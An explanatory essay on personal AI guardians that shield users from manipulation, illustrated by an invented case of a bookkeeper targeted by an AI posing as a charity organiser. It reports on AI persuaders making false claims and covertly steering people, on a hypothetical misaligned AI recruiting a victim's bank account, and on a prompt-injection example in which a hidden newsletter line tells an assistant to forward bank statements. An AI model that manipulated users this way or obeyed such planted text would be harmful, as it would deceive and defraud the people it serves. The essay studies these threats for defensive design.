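# Personal AI advisors as protection against manipulation by hostile AI

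## What a guardian is and what it is meant to guard against

A personal AI guardian is an AI system that works for one person. It filters the messages that reach its user, checks their claims, and advises the user when someone tries to manipulate them. Manipulation means influencing people by bypassing or exploiting their reasoning, and the manipulator may well be another AI system. Large language models, the technology behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, can now keep up a conversation for days and shift people's opinions. *Artificial Influence* (2023), an early analysis, listed reasons they might do this better than a dedicated human: a model can draft many replies and send the most persuasive one, it has no reputation to protect, and it never tires. A guardian is meant to give its user some of these advantages, which a person alone lacks.

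A guardian is a kind of advanced AI assistant, which Gabriel, Manzini and colleagues (2024) define in *The Ethics of Advanced AI Assistants* as an agent with a natural-language interface that plans and carries out sequences of actions on a user's behalf, in line with that user's expectations. They argue that such an assistant has to answer to the competing claims of users, developers and society. A guardian instead serves one user against everyone who might mislead that user. The closest thing to a design for one is the "guardian angel" in *Design Sketches* (2026), a set of rough designs from the research organisation Forethought. It works across a person's mail, chat, documents and phone, and prompts them just before they do something they would later regret.

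An invented case shows what the work would involve. A retired bookkeeper who lives alone gets a friendly message from an AI system posing as an organiser at a children's charity. For five weeks they exchange messages nearly every day about her garden, her old office and the charity's work abroad. In the sixth week the AI system asks her for £400 to release a shipment of school supplies, and she pays. Two weeks later it asks her, as a favour, to let the charity pass some payments through her bank account, since she knows how to keep books.

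A guardian could help her in four ways. It could filter her messages, letting some through, holding some back and shortening others. Filtering would catch little in the first five weeks, because no message would look objectionable on its own. The guardian could also check whether the charity exists, whether any shipment is waiting, and whether charities move money through volunteers' accounts. It could advise her when she is deciding, with a question, a warning or a suggestion that she ring the charity on its published number. And it could confirm who is speaking, though she also needs to know that the voice warning her is really her guardian. A guardian can do one of these jobs well and fail at another. For example, it could correctly verify every claim about the charity but miss that the organiser has nothing to do with it.

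Forethought concentrates on the advising job. Its guardian angel has detectors for financial, legal, privacy and interpersonal risks, and for signs that the user is tired or rushed. Its responses range from doing nothing to alerting a trusted third party. But its examples, an angry email and an expensive trade, are the user's own mistakes, which, unlike a hostile AI, do not adapt to the system that watches for them.

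### Three kinds of persuader

The bookkeeper's messages could come from very different sources. "Hostile AI" here means any AI system that acts against the user's interests, whether people direct it to or it pursues goals of its own. The evidence is much stronger for some of these cases than for others.

Fraud is the obvious threat for a guardian to guard against. For *Love, Lies, and Language Models*, Gressel, Pankajakshan and colleagues (2025) interviewed 145 insiders from the compounds, mostly in Southeast Asia, where criminal syndicates run romance scams. In one division they mapped, 87% of staff worked only on contacting victims and building trust through scripted text messages. All 34 insiders interviewed from late 2024 onwards said that operators used ChatGPT every day, though none described a scam that AI ran from start to finish. Trafficked labour was still cheaper, and syndicates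 left the final extraction of money to their most skilled people.

The same researchers then simulated the trust-building stage. For seven days, 22 volunteers chatted on WhatsApp with a human and an AI agent, believing both were human. On the last day, each partner asked the volunteer to install a harmless app. Ten volunteers (46%) complied with the AI's request and four (18%) with the human's. The size of this gap deserves little weight because the group was small, the two partners recommended different apps, and the human partners were university staff with six hours of training. Still, no other experiment has come as close to the bookkeeper's situation.

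The other use of a hired persuader is propaganda. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), an account of how its Claude models have been abused, describes a single operator in Bangladesh whose program produced at least 1,500 fake headlines and 300 false stories, aimed at rural party supporters with limited literacy. It also describes a commercial platform with about a thousand fake accounts and voter data for all 222 Malaysian parliamentary constituencies. These cases show that people try this, but they show very little about whether it works. Anthropic found no evidence that either operation spread to a wider public.

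A company whose assistant serves commercial ends is a less sinister persuader and probably a more common one. Suppose the charity is real and its fundraising platform runs the organiser, which is tuned to bring in donations. The request for £400 would look much the same, although the favour would not. In *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations*, Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro (2026) had 2,012 regular e-book readers pick a book from a real catalogue in which a random fifth of the titles were secretly sponsored. With a search engine that ranked sponsored titles high, 22.4% of readers chose one. With a chatbot that only listed them first, 26.8% did. When the researchers told the chatbot to push them, 61.2% did, and only 22.3% of readers in that group reported noticing any steering.

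A warning beforehand and a "Sponsored" label on each promoted title brought the rate down to 55.5%, a drop that Salvi and colleagues could not distinguish from chance. The stakes were tiny (a book, or a dollar instead), and the label came from the shop, not from a trusted adviser. Even so, the result should worry anyone who imagines a guardian that works by labelling messages. When the researchers told the chatbot to hide its intent, its success rate fell to 40.7%. A further problem in the commercial case is that the persuader is the assistant the user turned to for help.

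That leaves a misaligned AI, one whose goals differ from those its developers or users intended, which misleads or recruits people for its own purposes. Such a system might target the bookkeeper to use her bank account, since it cannot easily open one. No experiment has tested this. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) names it as a danger and adds that such systems might sway the people who audit them, but the researchers told every model what to argue for. Existing studies can measure how well models persuade people when told to, and it seems reasonable to assume that a model could use the same skill for its own ends. How it would choose its targets, how patient it would be, and whether it would work through several people at once are open questions.

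### How persuasive AI systems are now

The 2026 study is the best measurement of that skill. Hackenburg and colleagues, most of them at the University of Oxford and the UK government's AI Security Institute, ran four preregistered experiments with 18,978 conversations and 6,923 participants, not counting the persuaders. In the first three experiments, participants rated their agreement with one of ten UK policy positions on a scale from 0 to 100, chatted by text with a persuader, and rated it again. The researchers did not tell them whether the persuader was a human or an AI. A typical conversation lasted six exchanges and 14 minutes. The researchers measured each persuader's effect against a control group that had chatted with ChatGPT-4o about a neutral topic.

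The human persuaders were skilled or experienced. The "selected laypeople" were roughly the top tenth of 1,154 contestants in a persuasion tournament. The 56 debaters had all reached at least the semi-finals of a major international competition, and 4 were world champions. The debaters helped choose the topics, did about eight hours of paid research and competed for prizes of up to £1,000. The professional canvassers had held a median of roughly 10,000 conversations in their careers.

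| Human persuaders | Their effect (points) | AI's lead over them (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Random laypeople (132) | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Selected laypeople (87) | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Professional canvassers (19) | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| Elite debaters (56) | 8.3 | 4.6 |

No individual human did reliably better than the AI average. Among participants who began by opposing the position, 48% of those who talked to an AI ended up supporting it, compared with 24 to 34% of those who talked to a human, depending on the group the human belonged to.

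The researchers then tried to close the gap by giving 43 of the debaters two four-hour sessions with a tool that showed them how far each of their old conversations had moved the listener and what the AI would have written at any point. Afterward, the debaters wrote longer messages and made about 50% more claims, but their effect rose by only one point, which could be chance. Limiting the AI worked much better. Debaters had averaged 54 words a reply and taken about 95 seconds to write each one, while the AI produced 294 words in under a second. When the AI was held to human length and speed, it did exactly as well as the coached debaters.

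This last result suggests that a guardian might remove much of an AI persuader's advantage over a skilled human by condensing and delaying its messages. Hackenburg and colleagues did not test such a filter, and a slowed-down AI was still as persuasive as a coached champion, so filtering could at best bring the AI's persuasiveness down to that of a skilled human.

The fourth experiment measured donations instead of opinions. Participants talked either to an AI (Claude Opus 4.6) or to one of 18 canvassers from a firm that had spent seven years raising funds for Save the Children, and then decided how much of a £1 bonus to give to that charity. Compared with the control group, the canvassers raised the average gift by 6.6 pence and the AI raised it by 21.3 pence, more than three times as much.

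Most of these effects fade. When the researchers followed up with participants in September 2026, typically ten months after the opinion conversations, the AI's effect had shrunk from 12.9 points to 1.9 and the humans' effect was no longer detectable. The effect on donations had disappeared within about four and a half months. This is reassuring about politics but less so about the bookkeeper, who loses her £400 on the day she sends it. Participants were also paid volunteers who had agreed to chat with a stranger, and giving away part of a £1 bonus is very different from giving someone access to a bank account.

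### What makes them more persuasive, and what happens to the truth

Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025), in *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, compared different AI models to find out what makes them persuasive. In three experiments, 76,977 UK adults each talked with one of 19 models about one of 707 political issues. The team checked 466,769 of the models' factual claims with an AI fact-checker whose ratings agreed closely with those of professional fact-checkers.

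Larger models were somewhat more persuasive, with each tenfold increase in training computation adding about 1.6 points of persuasion. Two versions of GPT-4o, thought to be the same size, differed by 3.5 points because of how OpenAI had trained them after the initial training. Teaching a model to imitate about 9,000 successful conversations did almost nothing. But the researchers had more success when they trained a second model on 56,283 conversations to predict how far a reply would move the listener, and used it to pick the best of at least 12 candidate replies at every turn, much as *Artificial Influence* had anticipated. This added 2.3 points for open models, which anyone can download and modify, and raised a small one from about 6 points to about 9, level with the August 2024 version of GPT-4o. The average gain was only 0.6 points for models that had already been through a commercial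 laboratory's own training. So someone could build a persuasive AI without a leading company's best model, and safeguards at those companies would not stop them.

Of eight strategies, telling the model to offer facts and evidence was the most persuasive, with a gain of 10.6 points against 8.3 for a bare instruction to persuade. Storytelling and appeals to the listener's values did worse. Each additional checkable claim was associated with about 0.3 points more persuasion. The 2026 experiments support this. The AI made about 37 such claims per conversation and the slowed-down version about 12, and the number of claims predicted almost perfectly how persuasive each group of humans or models would be.

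Accuracy tended to fall as the models became more persuasive. Fact-checking rated 81% of all claims as accurate, but when Hackenburg and colleagues told the March 2025 version of GPT-4o to rely on information, its share of accurate claims fell from 78% to 62%. The reward-based training that made open models more persuasive also made them slightly less accurate. In the combination of settings that the researchers estimated to be the most persuasive, nearly 30% of claims were false.

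The false claims seem to be a by-product of packing in as many claims as possible, rather than what makes the models persuasive. When the team told one model to make things up, it made more false claims but was no more persuasive. Listeners also could not tell which claims were false. In the 2026 experiments, the share of a persuader's claims that were false had almost no relation to whether participants felt that the persuader had lied.

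No person can verify 37 claims in 14 minutes. A guardian perhaps could, but removing every false claim would leave most of the persuasive effect, because most of the claims were true and the true ones were about as persuasive as the false ones. Checking whether each claim is accurate does not reveal that the facts were selected to favor one side.

Of the ways an AI might persuade someone, people tend to fear its use of personal data most, but the evidence on this is mixed. In the 2025 experiments, giving the model a participant's attitudes, reasons or demographic details added 0.4 points on average and never more than one. *Successive Training Stages and Large Language Model Persuasion* (2026) contrasts this with a study by Salvi, Horta Ribeiro, Gallotti and West (2025), in which GPT-4 with personal information had 81.2% higher odds of persuading than a human without it. The two results conflict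 less than they appear to, because the 81.2% combines the effect of having the data with the effect of using GPT-4 instead of a human. *Sensed but Not Told* (2026) interprets the wider literature similarly, noting that other large studies find little gain from targeting over a strong generic prompt.

Getting people to act may be a separate skill from changing their minds. Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions*, found that conversations with AI raised the signing of real petitions by 19.7 percentage points, but found no correlation between how far a conversation moved attitudes and how far it moved behaviour. A guardian that watched only for changes in the bookkeeper's beliefs could therefore miss the request that gets her to act. Her case also lasts longer than nearly all of these experiments. A persuader learns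 far more from five weeks of daily messages than from a short questionnaire about someone's politics, and there is little evidence on such prolonged contact beyond the 22 volunteers on WhatsApp.

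## The proposals, from software agents of the 1990s to the designs of 2026

The idea of software that stands between people and their messages is much older than AI persuaders. Pattie Maes, a computer scientist at MIT, described it in *Agents that Reduce Work and Information Overload* (1994). She worried that the "information highway" would bring an explosion of new tasks and services while users still had to start every task by hand and monitor every event. She doubted that untrained people could work that way, and proposed an agent that would act as a personal assistant and learn the job from its user and from other users' agents.

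She had built such an agent for email, and in a 1995 interview preserved by Elon University she guessed that it would become a product within about two years. In other remarks in the university's collection, she said that agents would always make mistakes, because anyone who delegates gives up some accuracy, and that users would come to trust them only gradually. She also noticed that separate agents were each learning the same things, for example that mailing-list messages matter less than personal mail. They learned faster once they could draw on a shared library of experience.

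The mailing list in that example is only a nuisance, because nobody behind it is studying the filter and rewriting messages to get past it. The shared library, however, would matter a good deal to the bookkeeper, since an AI system that writes to her every day could just as easily be writing to hundreds of other people. Her guardian sees one friendly correspondent, while guardians that shared information might find the same organiser, with the same shipment of school supplies, in hundreds of inboxes. The two detailed designs of 2026 focus on a single user and give little attention to such sharing.

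The word "guardian" came later, for a different kind of system. In *Designing AI Systems that Obey Our Laws and Values* (2016), the sociologist Amitai Etzioni and his son Oren, then head of the Allen Institute for AI, called for "AI Guardians", oversight systems that would check whether working AI, such as the software in a self-driving car, stayed within the law and people's values. The University of Washington's computer science department summarised their argument in *We need "AI guardians" that adhere to human law and values* (2016), which says that every society has had overseers, such as supervisors for workers and accountants for businesses. A guardian of this kind works for society at large. It might inspect the system that writes to the bookkeeper, if anyone could get access to that system, but it would have no particular duty to her. The Etzionis also asked who would guard the guardians,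 and that question affects a person more directly when the guardian reads her mail.

A lecture from the same year, the University of Washington's *AI Safety*, applied the idea to hostile AI. The lecturer thought it very unlikely that an AI would spontaneously decide to kill people, but virtually certain that a bad human would tell one to. The lecture proposed good AI as the best defence against bad AI, with the Etzionis' guardians as the example. The idea that AI might protect people from hostile AI is therefore at least ten years old. In this version, however, the good AI monitors the bad one and doesn't advise the person the bad one is talking to.

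### Loyalty as the answer to commercial pressure

By 2025 the people calling for personal AI were mostly concerned with manipulation by companies. Alex Pentland, who has spent decades at MIT studying how people make decisions, helps run a project called Loyal Agents. In a podcast interview, SuperDataScience's *Why AI Keeps Failing Society, with Stanford Professor Alex "Sandy" Pentland*, he asked whether an agent serves Amazon or you. The project grew out of a workshop at Stanford in April 2025. Consumer Reports' *Defining 'Loyalty' for AI Agents* describes the project and gives the example of Bob, who asks his agent for a dishwasher. A loyal agent compares machines on price, efficiency and reliability, while a disloyal one steers him to whichever manufacturer pays its provider the highest commission. The example resembles the bookshop experiment of Salvi and colleagues, but Loyal Agents also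 brings in the law.

The participants discussed three legal relationships that a provider could have with its user. As a fiduciary, the provider must put the user's interests first, as a lawyer must for a client. As a technology provider, it supplies a tool and disclaims responsibility for what the tool does, as some companies' terms already do. As a contractor, it owes whatever the contract lists. A promise of loyalty in the terms of service would prove little, so the workshop also called for independent audits and for simulations that test whether an agent's choices favour whoever pays its provider.

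Two other works of that year share the diagnosis. *Build Agent Advocates, Not Platform Agents* (2025) warns that the big platforms will by default run the agents people use, which would extend the power those platforms already have. It proposes public access to computing power and independent models, open technical standards, and market rules that stop platforms from shutting out competitors. *Rise of the KnowMeBots* (2025), a law article, proposes trusted personal agents that would question and contest institutions' automated decisions, such as the refusal of a loan or benefit.

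Ordinary people seem to want something similar. Pentland's group asked residents of Washington, DC, what they wanted from AI in city government. People with two jobs and three children wanted a personal AI to defend them against the city by dealing with its regulations, finding opportunities and filling in forms. Pentland told SuperDataScience that none of the experts had expected this answer.

Pentland says it is a mistake to let an AI tell you what to do, at least for the next several years, because the systems are not reliable enough. LegalTech Monitor's *The Power of Choice* (2025) reports a talk in which he preferred the term "reflection agents" for agents that help people think without handing them answers.

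Loyalty matters a great deal when the persuader is the user's own assistant, but it does much less for the bookkeeper. Her agent could be perfectly loyal, bound by law and audited every month, and still mistake the charity's organiser for a kind man with an interest in gardens. To catch him, someone has to specify what the agent monitors, what triggers it and what it then does. Forethought outlined an answer in January 2026, and the writer Gwern Branwen proposed a very different one that summer.

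### Forethought's design applied to the bookkeeper

Most assistants wait until someone asks them something. Forethought calls these "angels in the pocket" and wants its guardian to sit on the shoulder and run all the time. For the bookkeeper, always being on is the design's most important feature, because she has no reason to ask anyone about a friend.

The guardian first collects context: recent keystrokes and chats, changes to documents, who the recipients are and how the user knows them, what she has promised, and how crowded her calendar is. As much of this as possible stays on her own device. Classifiers (programs that sort inputs into categories) then look for risks, including ethical and reputational ones, and for a "hot state", Forethought's term for a user too tired, rushed or upset to decide well. Finally, the guardian responds at one of five levels: silence, a faint visual cue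 that she can expand, a gentle question, an explicit warning with an analysis, or, if she has switched it on, an alert to a trusted person. It also offers one-click ways out, such as putting the decision off or getting a second opinion.

The table applies these steps to her case. Forethought gives no thresholds, so the judgements in the table are guesses at how a sensible version would behave.

| Moment | Context | Detectors | Response |
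|---|---|---|---|
| Weeks 1 to 5 | Daily chat with a new contact whom nobody else she writes to knows | Friendly, unhurried talk; no risk, no hot state | Silence |
| Week 6: she is about to send £400 | A first payment to a new payee, at the request of someone she has never met | Some financial risk, though charities do ask for money and she can afford it | A question: has she rung the charity on its published number? |
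| Week 8: she is about to lend her bank account | The earlier payment, and a request to receive and pass on other people's money | Serious legal and financial risk | An explicit warning and, if she has allowed it, an alert to the person she chose |

In this run the guardian does nothing for five weeks, then has one good chance to intervene before the user sends the money. That may be enough, because the design watches what the user is about to do more than what the other side writes. The organiser can make his messages look innocent, but he eventually has to ask for a payment, and a payment is much easier to recognise than a manipulative sentence.

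Other parts of the design would help her less. The hot-state classifiers check whether someone is rushed or upset, but the five weeks of gentle conversation are meant to prevent both, and when she pays she is calm and pleased to be useful. The guardian also compares actions with the user's stated values, but hers include giving to children's charities, so the payment would appear consistent with them.

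Feedback is a subtler problem. Forethought wants the guardian to aim at what the user will endorse later, on reflection, and to measure success that way. For a related tool that recommends things to read, it suggests asking people a few days afterwards whether the item was worthwhile. This works for an angry email, which most people regret by the next morning. But a few days after sending the £400, the bookkeeper still believes in the shipment, and she would tell the guardian that its question was unnecessary and a little insulting. If the guardian learns from her ratings, it will question her less in week eight. In a fraud that lasts for months, the victim's regret, which the guardian needs to learn from, comes only after the fraud has ended.

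Forethought thinks every component could be built today, though combining them into one system would be at least a major software project. The hard parts are gathering context smoothly and making the guardian reliable enough that people find it useful and not irritating. Running costs could also be significant. Forethought suggests starting small, perhaps with an add-on for Gmail or Outlook that flags a heated email and proposes a cooling-off period, and selling first to organisations where mistakes are expensive, such as finance firms. It expects some people to find guardians paternalistic, so it recommends presenting them as a way to catch silly mistakes. This is a reasonable business plan, but the bookkeeper would be among the last to get a guardian, since Forethought expects that many people will not care enough to look for one.

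### Branwen's model of one person

In *Guardian Angels* (2026), Gwern Branwen describes calling his great-aunt to ask whether he could borrow her driveway and repeatedly reaching a full voicemail box. Her daughter eventually explained that this was deliberate. There were so many phone scams that the great-aunt no longer trusted herself to handle calls, so she screened them all through her daughter. Branwen asks why he should expect to do any better in a few years, when the callers are AI systems. The dangers he lists include the long investment scams known as pig butchering, ecosystems of synthetic media, and a single stranger who uses a bot to target someone.

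Branwen wants a language model to protect its user by becoming as much like them as possible. Forethought's guardian observes a person from outside and applies general categories of risk, whereas Branwen's model would learn to predict what its user would write, choose and refuse, and then act on those predictions. He also wants the model to do most of its owner's work, and he aims to increase his own output as a writer a hundredfold.

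Branwen complains that existing chatbots cannot really learn who they are working for. A language model's behaviour depends on its weights, the billions of numbers set during training, and companies freeze these before release. Whatever a user tells the model afterwards goes into its context window, the text it can take into account at one time, and is lost when the conversation ends. What companies call memory is usually a short file of facts, such as the user's city. He points out that an hour spent correcting such a model is wasted, because the correction never reaches the weights.

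So he would keep changing the weights while the model is in use, with a technique called dynamic evaluation. A language model assigns a probability to each word that might come next. When the actual word arrives, the system computes a penalty, the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave that word. A probability of 0.1 gives a penalty of about 2.3, and 0.5 gives about 0.7. The system then works out how each weight contributed to the penalty and adjusts all of them slightly in the direction that would have lowered it. Ordinary training works the same way, but here it never stops, and the text is one person's letters, messages and corrections. If the bookkeeper repeatedly writes that she always rings people back before paying them, a model that learns this way will assign such sentences steadily higher probabilities.

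This has two well-known problems. Networks that learn new material tend to lose old skills, which researchers call catastrophic forgetting. Branwen regards forgetting as largely solved for large models, so long as the system keeps mixing in a little general text, perhaps 5% on top of the new data, but not everyone in the field is so confident. He is more cautious about the second problem, that a model often learns a fact only in the form in which it appeared in training and cannot use it when asked about it in a different way. His remedy is to have the model write paraphrases, questions and answers, and comments on each new item, and train on those too.

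A person's everyday messages are mostly predictable and show little about what the person would do in an unusual situation. The model therefore has to ask questions, and its choice of questions matters a lot. Suppose it is trying to find the largest gift the bookkeeper would make without checking the charity first, and the answer lies between nothing and £1,024. Ten questions that each halve the remaining range would settle it to within a pound, while questions about random amounts would take roughly two thousand. Researchers call this active learning. Branwen already uses a simple version, a prompt that tells a model to think up many questions, write several possible answers to each, and ask him only the most interesting one. He expects many questions at first, falling to a few hard ones a day.

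The example assumes that she has a fixed limit and knows what it is. It also leaves open how the model can tell when it needs to ask. Branwen's solution is to run several models side by side, each trained a little differently on the same person. The system acts when they agree and otherwise asks its owner, treating disagreement as a measure of its own uncertainty. This approach has a good record when models are uncertain because they have seen too little data. It is less reassuring against a patient persuader, because all the models would have read the same five weeks of messages from the organiser and might agree about him and be wrong.

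Continuous learning makes this worse in one way, because the models also learn from the persuader's messages. Branwen would also keep everything in a log that the system can add to but never alter, which offers some protection because the system can train a new model from it at any time. If the bookkeeper's family discovered the fraud, they could in principle label the organiser's messages as fraudulent and retrain the guardian.

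### Cost and sealed servers

A model that learns during use must compute how each weight contributed to an error, which takes about twice as much work as making the prediction. Branwen therefore estimates that it needs more than three times the compute of a frozen model. For three models he writes "more than six times", although his own rule of thumb gives nine. He adds that a personal model could be smaller and that, by one estimate, better algorithms cut the compute needed for a given level of performance to about a third each year in 2024 and 2025. At that rate, two years of progress would offset even a ninefold increase.

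His best-known figure is that a guardian should cost more than $1,000 a month as of mid-2026. He means it as a design constraint, to stop builders from crippling the system to save money, and did not get it by adding up these items. He also complains about programmers who are shocked by a tool that costs over $100 a month. The first customers would be chief executives and researchers, some with a dedicated graphics processor, and cheaper versions would follow. At the starting price, the bookkeeper would spend more on her guardian in the first month than the organiser took from her.

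A model trained on someone's whole correspondence would also be very valuable to a thief. Branwen advises against running it at home, where thieves and relatives can get at it and few people want to maintain a server. He also considers ordinary cloud services inadequate, because American law gives little privacy to data that people hand to a third party. He expects guardians to run on sealed servers in data centres. A chip in such a server uses a secret key to sign a fingerprint of the running software, a procedure called attestation. The user's device checks the signature and the fingerprint before it sends anything over an encrypted connection. If someone has altered the software, the fingerprint no longer matches. The check confirms which program is running, but not whether that program has good judgement.

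### Whether a fixed owner stops injected instructions

In a prompt injection, an attacker plants text in something an AI system will read, and the system treats the text as an instruction. A guardian that reads all of its user's mail is an obvious target. An attacker could send the bookkeeper a newsletter with a hidden instruction for her assistant to forward her bank statements.

Branwen argues that today's chatbots fall for this partly because they work for everyone. Any instruction, however odd, would be legitimate for some user, so a model with no fixed owner has no basis for rejecting it as absurd. Computer scientists call such a program a confused deputy, meaning one that can be tricked into using its privileges for the wrong person. A model trained to be one particular retired bookkeeper would have such a basis. She has never sent her bank statements to a stranger and has no reason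 to begin, so the model would treat the hidden line as unsolicited mail rather than as her instruction. If it was still unsure, it would ask her. He adds that a successful attack on a frozen model works again the next day because the model has not changed.

He introduces this argument with the words "I speculate" and reports no experiment. Some critics doubt that the general-purpose assistant persona causes the weakness. They see any persona as a thin layer over a model that continues whatever text it is given, so attackers would only need a different kind of text. Attackers might, for example, pose as a new source of information about the owner's personality, or offer the model a better way to reflect on her preferences. A model whose whole purpose is to learn about its owner might be especially vulnerable to such attacks.

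Even if Branwen is right about hidden instructions, the argument covers only requests that are out of character, and a skilled persuader makes requests that are in character. The organiser asks a generous woman to help a children's charity, and a bookkeeper to do some bookkeeping. A faithful copy of the woman would predict that she would agree, and it would be right, because she did. A model that imitated Branwen's great-aunt would likewise be as easy to trick on the phone as she is, whereas the daughter is useful because she is a different person.

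Branwen would presumably reply that he wants the model to produce what its owner would produce "but with higher quality". A better-informed copy of the bookkeeper, with her generosity and the patience to look up the charity's registration, might protect her. But the protection would then come from the improvement rather than the resemblance, and critics say that nearly all of the difficulty lies in making that improvement and that he has hidden it. Nobody has a reliable way to increase an imitation's intelligence without changing its loyalties and values.

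### Which of a person's wishes to copy

Branwen calls such a model trustworthy "by definition", because it shares its owner's values. His readers soon pointed out that people's values are not consistent. Someone addicted to online betting wants to bet and also wants to stop, and a model that learned from her behaviour could either find her better odds or help her quit. A person who is losing their faith, or thinking of leaving a marriage, might want help to stay and, a few months later, want help to leave. The bookkeeper wants to be careful with money and also wants to be someone who helps without asking for receipts. Her letters express both wishes, and a model can predict her next sentence accurately without that settling which wish it should serve.

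Branwen would have the model ask its owner most questions of this kind. He also thinks the problem is smaller than it looks, because a personal model does not have to settle what is good in general and only has to avoid drifting too far from its owner within one lifetime. Asking helps when the owner has a settled view that the model has not yet discovered, but in the cases that matter here, the owner's answer depends on when the model asks. Before the organiser first wrote, the bookkeeper would probably have said that she never sends money to strangers, while in week six she would say that he is not a stranger.

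Copying a person's values can also go wrong because many wishes refer to the person who has them, such as the wish to be comfortable or admired. A model that learns these wishes by imitation may end up wanting comfort or admiration for itself, and so become the person's rival. It is hard to say how likely this is with a model that mostly drafts letters. Still, a model with "the same values" as a person could want that person to be comfortable or want comfort for itself, and only the first would make it an ally.

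The other common complaint is about dependence. Critics see people handing over their thinking and then hoping that the system stays loyal once it is cleverer than they are. In Branwen's picture, the guardian writes, plans, screens messages and takes part in politics for its owner, who answers a few questions a day. He wants the guardian to take up little of the owner's attention, but he warns against removing the questions altogether, since a guardian that never asks is either badly calibrated or working for someone else. Branwen shares the critics' worry about the loss of human influence. He expects companies to replace workers whom AI cannot make far more productive, and he would rather people direct a copy of themselves than lose their place to a stranger's machine. One of his three principles is that the guardian should help its owner develop, so that there is something worth copying.

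He may be right about jobs. But when people delegate heavily to an agent for protection against manipulation, they gradually lose the knowledge they need to notice when it goes wrong. A bookkeeper who has not read her mail for two years cannot easily tell that something is missing from it. Pentland's reflection agents and Forethought's nudges are less ambitious, but they leave decisions to users, who stay in practice at making them.

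### Thinking Machines and the first prototypes

*The Future Worth Building Is Human*, the July 2026 manifesto of the American AI company Thinking Machines Lab, lists four directions: strong models that people can customise, tools for customising them, better interfaces and published research. It mentions Branwen once, in a source note to a sentence warning that a central model whose behaviour changes a great deal with prompts is open to repeated attacks. The manifesto does not support the claim in Envisioning's *LLM Guardian Angel* (2026), an entry in a technology institute's glossary, that the company adopted Branwen's framing and listed guardian angels among its technical directions.

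The two do agree that a user's values have to be in a model's weights. Thinking Machines argues that prompts change the surface and leave deeper habits alone, and it promotes itself as a way for people to train those weights. Its main concern is organisations that want to keep their expertise. It does not list protection from manipulation among its purposes, and Branwen had described the company as focused on simple business uses.

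In the same month it released Inkling, an open-weight model. According to MINT Research (2026), Inkling has 975 billion parameters, of which 41 billion are active at a time, and the company's own tests found that it added no material danger beyond existing open models in areas including manipulation. Someone building a guardian like Branwen's could start from such a model, though it is far too large for a hobbyist's equipment.

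Branwen, who has founded a company called Guardian Angel Intelligence, planned a smaller project for the summer of 2026. His prototype is a model of himself, with fewer than 100 billion parameters and about a gigabyte of his own writing as training data, including more than a million chat messages. He would judge it by how well it predicts recent comments that he kept out of the training, and by whether it can turn a one-sentence topic into an essay he would publish unchanged. Good results on these tests of imitation would support the claim that a model can learn one person closely, but they would not show whether it can spot a fraud aimed at that person. Testing that would require an experiment in which someone actively tries to deceive both the person and the model.

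The loyal-agent projects have the advantage of institutional backing. Consumer Reports' *Building Trusted AI Agents for Consumers* describes a second workshop, attended by people from Anthropic, Microsoft, OpenAI and Visa, among others, where the organisers moved from principles to prototypes. They asked how a consumer authorises an agent, who is responsible when it makes a mistake, and how to protect privacy. Consumer Reports' *Meet Your Loyal AI Defender* describes a hypothetical agent that helps someone buy an appliance and is still available to help when the appliance develops a musty smell. That agent deals with a seller, who is a much easier opponent than a manipulator who spends five weeks making friendly conversation about the user's garden.

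## How a filter could tell manipulation from legitimate persuasion

A guardian facing such a manipulator has to distinguish his messages from an honest fundraiser's, even though the two may match word for word. Its detector, the part that labels messages as manipulative or not, therefore needs a definition of manipulation that it can apply to things a machine can observe. Philosophers and computer scientists have proposed several definitions, and three difficult cases show how they differ.

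A health agency sends smokers a photograph of a diseased lung with accurate figures on cancer. A charity raises money by telling the true story of one hungry girl. In an example from *Characterizing Manipulation from AI Systems* (Carroll, Chan and colleagues, 2023), someone who wants to keep you off a plane tells you about recent crashes that really happened. Most people would probably call the crash stories manipulative and the lung photograph legitimate, but would disagree about the hungry girl.

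### Hidden influence and faulty states of mind

The philosophers Daniel Susser, Beate Roessler and Helen Nissenbaum (2019) define manipulation as intentional, covert influence that exploits a person's weaknesses as a decision-maker. People cannot consent to influence they do not notice, and they may fail to resist it. *DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster* (2026), a study of an interface that shows users a chatbot's tactics, applies this idea to AI systems that steer users towards a hidden objective.

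A guardian could look for hidden influence by comparing what a persuader claims to want with what he later asks for. In the bookkeeper's case, only the sequence reveals the manipulation. The organiser talks about gardening, then asks for £400, then asks to use her bank account.

It is less clear what has to be hidden. The health agency conceals neither its aim nor its method. The charity is open about wanting money, but few readers know that one named child tends to draw more donations than a statistic about thousands. If hiding the method is enough, the charity is manipulating its readers, and so is most advertising. Carroll and colleagues doubt that any answer would fit every context. They also say that asking people whether they noticed an influence is unreliable, since the question itself may prompt them to say yes. *Strengthening the EU AI Act* (2023) accepts covertness as a good proxy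 for manipulation but warns that relying on it sometimes backfires. The philosopher Michael Klenk argues that manipulation can happen in plain view. For example, a relative may sulk openly until she gets her way.

Robert Noggle, another philosopher, argues that manipulators try to give someone a faulty mental state, such as a belief that the evidence does not support or an emotion out of proportion to its object. His account fits most people's judgement of all three cases. Fear is a fitting response to lung cancer and pity to a hungry child, but a reader who concludes from the crash stories that flying is more dangerous than driving has a false belief.

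A guardian could check a reader's belief about a risk by asking the reader to estimate it and comparing the answer with accident statistics. Fear and pity are harder to check, because no statistic gives the right amount of either. In Noggle's original 1996 account, whether influence is manipulative depends on the influencer's own standards, so someone who sincerely thinks a danger deserves panic does not manipulate people by spreading panic. A detector using this account would have to know what the sender believes, which is hard with a person and harder with an AI.

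### Incentive, intent, covertness and harm

Carroll and colleagues wanted a way to measure manipulation by AI systems even when the designers did not intend it. They describe four dimensions of manipulation and discuss the problems with each, but do not settle on a single definition.

An AI system has an incentive to influence people if doing so raises its reward in training. Researchers can show this with a diagram whose nodes represent the system's decisions, relevant facts about the world and the reward. If a path from decision to reward runs through the reader's feelings, the system has an incentive to control those feelings. A fundraising chatbot rewarded for donations has this incentive because its messages affect how readers feel, which affects whether they donate. But a system may never act on such an incentive. It may also manipulate people without one, because language models learn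 from novels and web pages full of manipulative characters.

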